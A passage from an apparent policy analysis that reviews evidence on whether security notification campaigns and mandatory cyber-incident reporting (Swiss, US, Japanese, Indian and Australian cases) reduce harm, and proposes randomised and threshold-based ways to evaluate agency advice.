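Most of this research predates 2025 and the models that prompted the advisories. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) obtained some of the best results in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They found 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without a setting that partly hides visitors' internet addresses. They randomly assigned the owners to receive a letter, an email or no message at first. Two months later, 56.6% of the contacted owners had fixed the setting, compared with 9.2% of those not yet contacted.

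The sender and the argument made a large difference. After letters from a university law group that called the problem a breach of data protection law, 76.3% of owners changed the setting, compared with 33.9% after emails from computer scientists that called it a privacy issue. However, the setting was easy to change and the owners had no reason to keep it, whereas an outdated server that runs a company's billing system is much harder to fix.

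*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) examined websites where criminals had planted PDF files to lure visitors. The researchers sent 1,522 emails to try to reach the operators of some of these sites. Afterwards, 29.6% of the files on those sites were gone, compared with 6.1% on the other sites.

The newest study is much less encouraging. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) looked for weaknesses visible from the internet at 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March 2026. They emailed individual reports covering 43 of the organisations' web domains and scanned again in November. About half of the serious weaknesses were gone, both at organisations that had received a report and at those that had not.

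| Experiment | What needed fixing | Fixed after a notification | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maass and colleagues | Privacy setting on German websites | 56.6% | 9.2% |
| *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* | Criminals' PDF files on other people's websites | 29.6% | 6.1% |
| Vallet and Monnier | Serious weaknesses at French maritime organisations | 52% | 54% |

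The French result is weak evidence that notifications don't work. It is based on 44 weaknesses in one group and 35 in the other, so it is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 24 percentage points fewer repairs to 20 points more. The study doesn't describe assigning organisations to the groups at random, and some in the comparison group may have received a report that the researchers had no record of. A trade newspaper also published a summary of the findings in April, which could have prompted repairs in both groups.

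The 54% may be its most useful figure, because an agency that sent warnings and found half the problems gone eight months later might easily credit its warnings. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings about devices that were open to ransomware attacks, and later reported that 852 of the devices (49%) were patched, protected in another way or offline. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those owners would have acted anyway.

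*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviewed ten campaigns from 2014 to 2024 that notified owners of security problems in their systems. The share of owners who fixed the problem ranged from about 2% among those with misconfigured servers that control household devices to 87% among customers whose internet provider restricted their connection until they acted. Among customers the same provider emailed, 75% fixed the problem, far more than usually do after emails from researchers, probably because they knew the sender.

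Many notices fail because nobody reads them. In 2016, researchers contacted the owners of 35,832 vulnerable websites, but only about 6% of their reports reached a reader. About 40% of the problems in those reports were then fixed. Maass and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by looking up every address by hand. This took about 75 seconds per site, so 100,000 sites would take one person about a year of work. Manual lookup was feasible only because German law requires nearly all websites to publish their owners' contact details.

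Studies disagree about what else makes a notice effective. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, a randomised experiment on 581 hacked German websites, reports that earlier findings on the best sender and wording were often inconsistent. Repeated reminders made no difference in one experiment and a small difference in another.

Results are also mixed when national CERTs pass the notices on. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that this was ineffective in two large campaigns because the CERTs could not handle so many vulnerable systems. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a more successful attempt in 2018, when researchers alerted 168 national CERTs to badly configured name servers, the machines that translate web addresses into numerical ones. The researchers linked to a page where each CERT could compare its country's progress with others', and repairs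 sped up.

By the end of three campaigns, owners had fixed 98% of the vulnerable domains but only 54% of the vulnerable name servers. Much of the improvement probably came from a few operators that each managed many domains. A CERT with few staff could first call the companies that run the largest number of vulnerable systems.

Notifying a service provider of a security flaw doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed people at 24 web hosting companies and agencies in eleven countries. Most handled such notices routinely, but they regarded flaws in a customer's website as the customer's responsibility, and low hosting fees gave them little reason to do more. This is a problem for CERT-In's advice to small firms, which relies heavily on service providers, because a shop and its hosting company may each assume that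 the other deals with security warnings.

All these experiments count repairs rather than prevented attacks, and fixing a flaw that no attacker would have used does not prevent an attack. Letters that persuade three-quarters of owners to make repairs within two months would also be too slow for flaws that attackers start using within days.

### What mandatory reporting has changed

Mandatory reporting reduces harm to other organisations only if the victim's report contains useful information, the agency turns it into a warning, and those organisations act on the warning before they are attacked. The victim may also lose less if the agency helps it recover. Most published figures cover only the number of reports.

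Switzerland has some of the clearest figures. Since 1 April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had 24 hours to report a cyberattack. The rule is meant to help victims and warn other operators in time, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Obligation to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure comes into force*. The agency received 164 reports in the first six months and called the results positive (*Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures*, 2025). In its annual report, the Swiss NCSC (2026) said that operators were reporting attacks on time, but it can judge this only for the attacks it knows about.

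Swissinfo's *Almost one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures* gives 325 reports for 2025. If nearly all of them arrived after the reporting duty began in April, the monthly rate roughly doubled in the last quarter. Fines of up to 100,000 Swiss francs for failing to report took effect on 1 October and may have prompted more reports. There may also have been more attacks, or more operators may have learned of the duty. If the total includes voluntary reports from before April, the increase was smaller.

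The Swiss reporting duty has at least widened the audience for warnings. save.ch's *Cyber attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that many more organisations now exchange information with the agency and so receive its warnings directly. The next step is to find out how many of them blocked an attack because of a warning.

A few cases show that one victim's report can protect others. In June 2023 the US State Department noticed unusual access to its email and alerted Microsoft. Microsoft found that a Chinese hacking group had forged the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, and had used them to read mail at 22 organisations. Microsoft blocked the forged tokens for all its customers, and CISA and the FBI published advice on detecting similar activity.

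American federal agencies must report such incidents to CISA, so this is partly a success for mandatory reporting. But the department's call to Microsoft stopped the attack, and it had strong reasons to make that call even without a legal duty. The department had also paid for more detailed logs than many other victims, and probably wouldn't have noticed the attack without them.

Voluntary reports have been just as valuable. In December 2020 the security company FireEye voluntarily disclosed that spies had broken into its network through a tampered update to SolarWinds software, which about 18,000 organisations had installed. On the day FireEye published its findings about the update, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the software. By then the spies had been inside some networks for months.

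Japan's experience in October 2026 shows how a disclosure can help organisations unconnected to the victim's systems. Times Car had lost scans of its customers' driving licences, which criminals could use to impersonate them. Pritchard reports that the financial regulator at one point told banks not to accept driving licences as proof of identity for new accounts. The regulator could not have known to do this if the company had not disclosed the loss. The measure also inconvenienced honest customers, and there is no published estimate of how much fraud it prevented.

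The NCSC's November warning also drew on incidents reported by organisations, in a country where few organisations are legally required to report them. India's reporting duty is much broader, but it played a less visible part in CERT-In's October advisory. CERT-In credits voluntary disclosures by AI companies and its own forensic work and threat hunting, though some of the forensic work may have begun with a victim's report.

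The best evidence that a reporting law can reduce harm comes from a different kind of law, which requires companies to tell customers about data breaches. Most American states adopted one during the 2000s, but in different years. In 2011 the economists Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states that had such a law with those that did not yet, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. A customer who learns of a breach can watch for fraud or block new loans in their name. More has to happen before CERT-In's rule can reduce harm, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well that rule works.

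### Separating advice from attack volume

Total harm from cyberattacks depends on how many attacks criminals attempt, what share succeed and how much damage each success does. AI raises the number of attempts, while advice can lower the success rate and the damage from each success. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in one year and 2% succeed, causing 200 intrusions. The next year they make 30,000 attempts, but better defences cut the success rate to 1%. Intrusions rise to 300, so the advice appears to have failed even though each attempt was half as likely to succeed.

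Agencies mostly publish the number of incidents. They can't tell from that number alone whether their advice worked, because it may have prevented some attacks while the number of attempts rose. They would need to count attempts as well. Some security companies already do, using sensors on large numbers of servers or decoy machines that exist only to attract attackers. Agencies would have to use the same sensors throughout, since adding more would make attacks appear to rise.

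They would also need to follow the same organisations over time. An agency could scan a fixed group of companies every month for exposed systems and unpatched flaws, as Vallet and Monnier did twice. A sudden improvement just after an advisory would suggest that the advisory had worked, especially if companies improved more on the measures it recommended than on others. The cause would still be uncertain in a month like April 2026, when companies were also reading about Claude Mythos in the newspapers.

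Random assignment would solve that problem for direct warnings. If CERT-In has 5,000 vulnerable firms to contact and can manage only 1,000 a week, it could choose the order at random. After the first week, it could compare repairs and intrusions at the 1,000 firms it had warned with those at the other 4,000. No firm would wait longer on average than it does now. Even a week's delay may be too long if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, and in that case the agency should warn the most exposed firms first. It could still randomly vary the sender or wording among firms warned on the same day.

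Agencies cannot withhold a public advisory from half the country, but they could randomly choose some firms to also receive a phone call or practical help. Comparing those firms with the rest would show how much the extra help adds to published advice. Japan could do this with its new team for vulnerable companies if more companies ask for help than the team can handle at once.

The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of whether a reporting duty reduces harm, because a new duty increases that number even if attacks stay the same. Researchers could instead compare businesses just above and just below a reporting threshold. In Australia, businesses with a turnover just above A$3 million must report ransom payments, while most of those just below need not, and the two groups are otherwise much alike. Researchers could compare how often each group suffers a repeat attack and how long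 it takes to recover. They would need data from a survey or from insurers, since firms below the threshold don't have to report.

A threshold comparison would show whether reporting helps the firms that report, but not whether it protects others. To find that out, an agency would have to record when each report arrived, when it sent a warning based on that report and who received the warning. It could then ask the recipients whether they had found the same attacker in their logs and, if so, whether that was before or after any damage. An agency that did this for even fifty reports a year could show how often a report arriving within six hours had helped another organisation in time.
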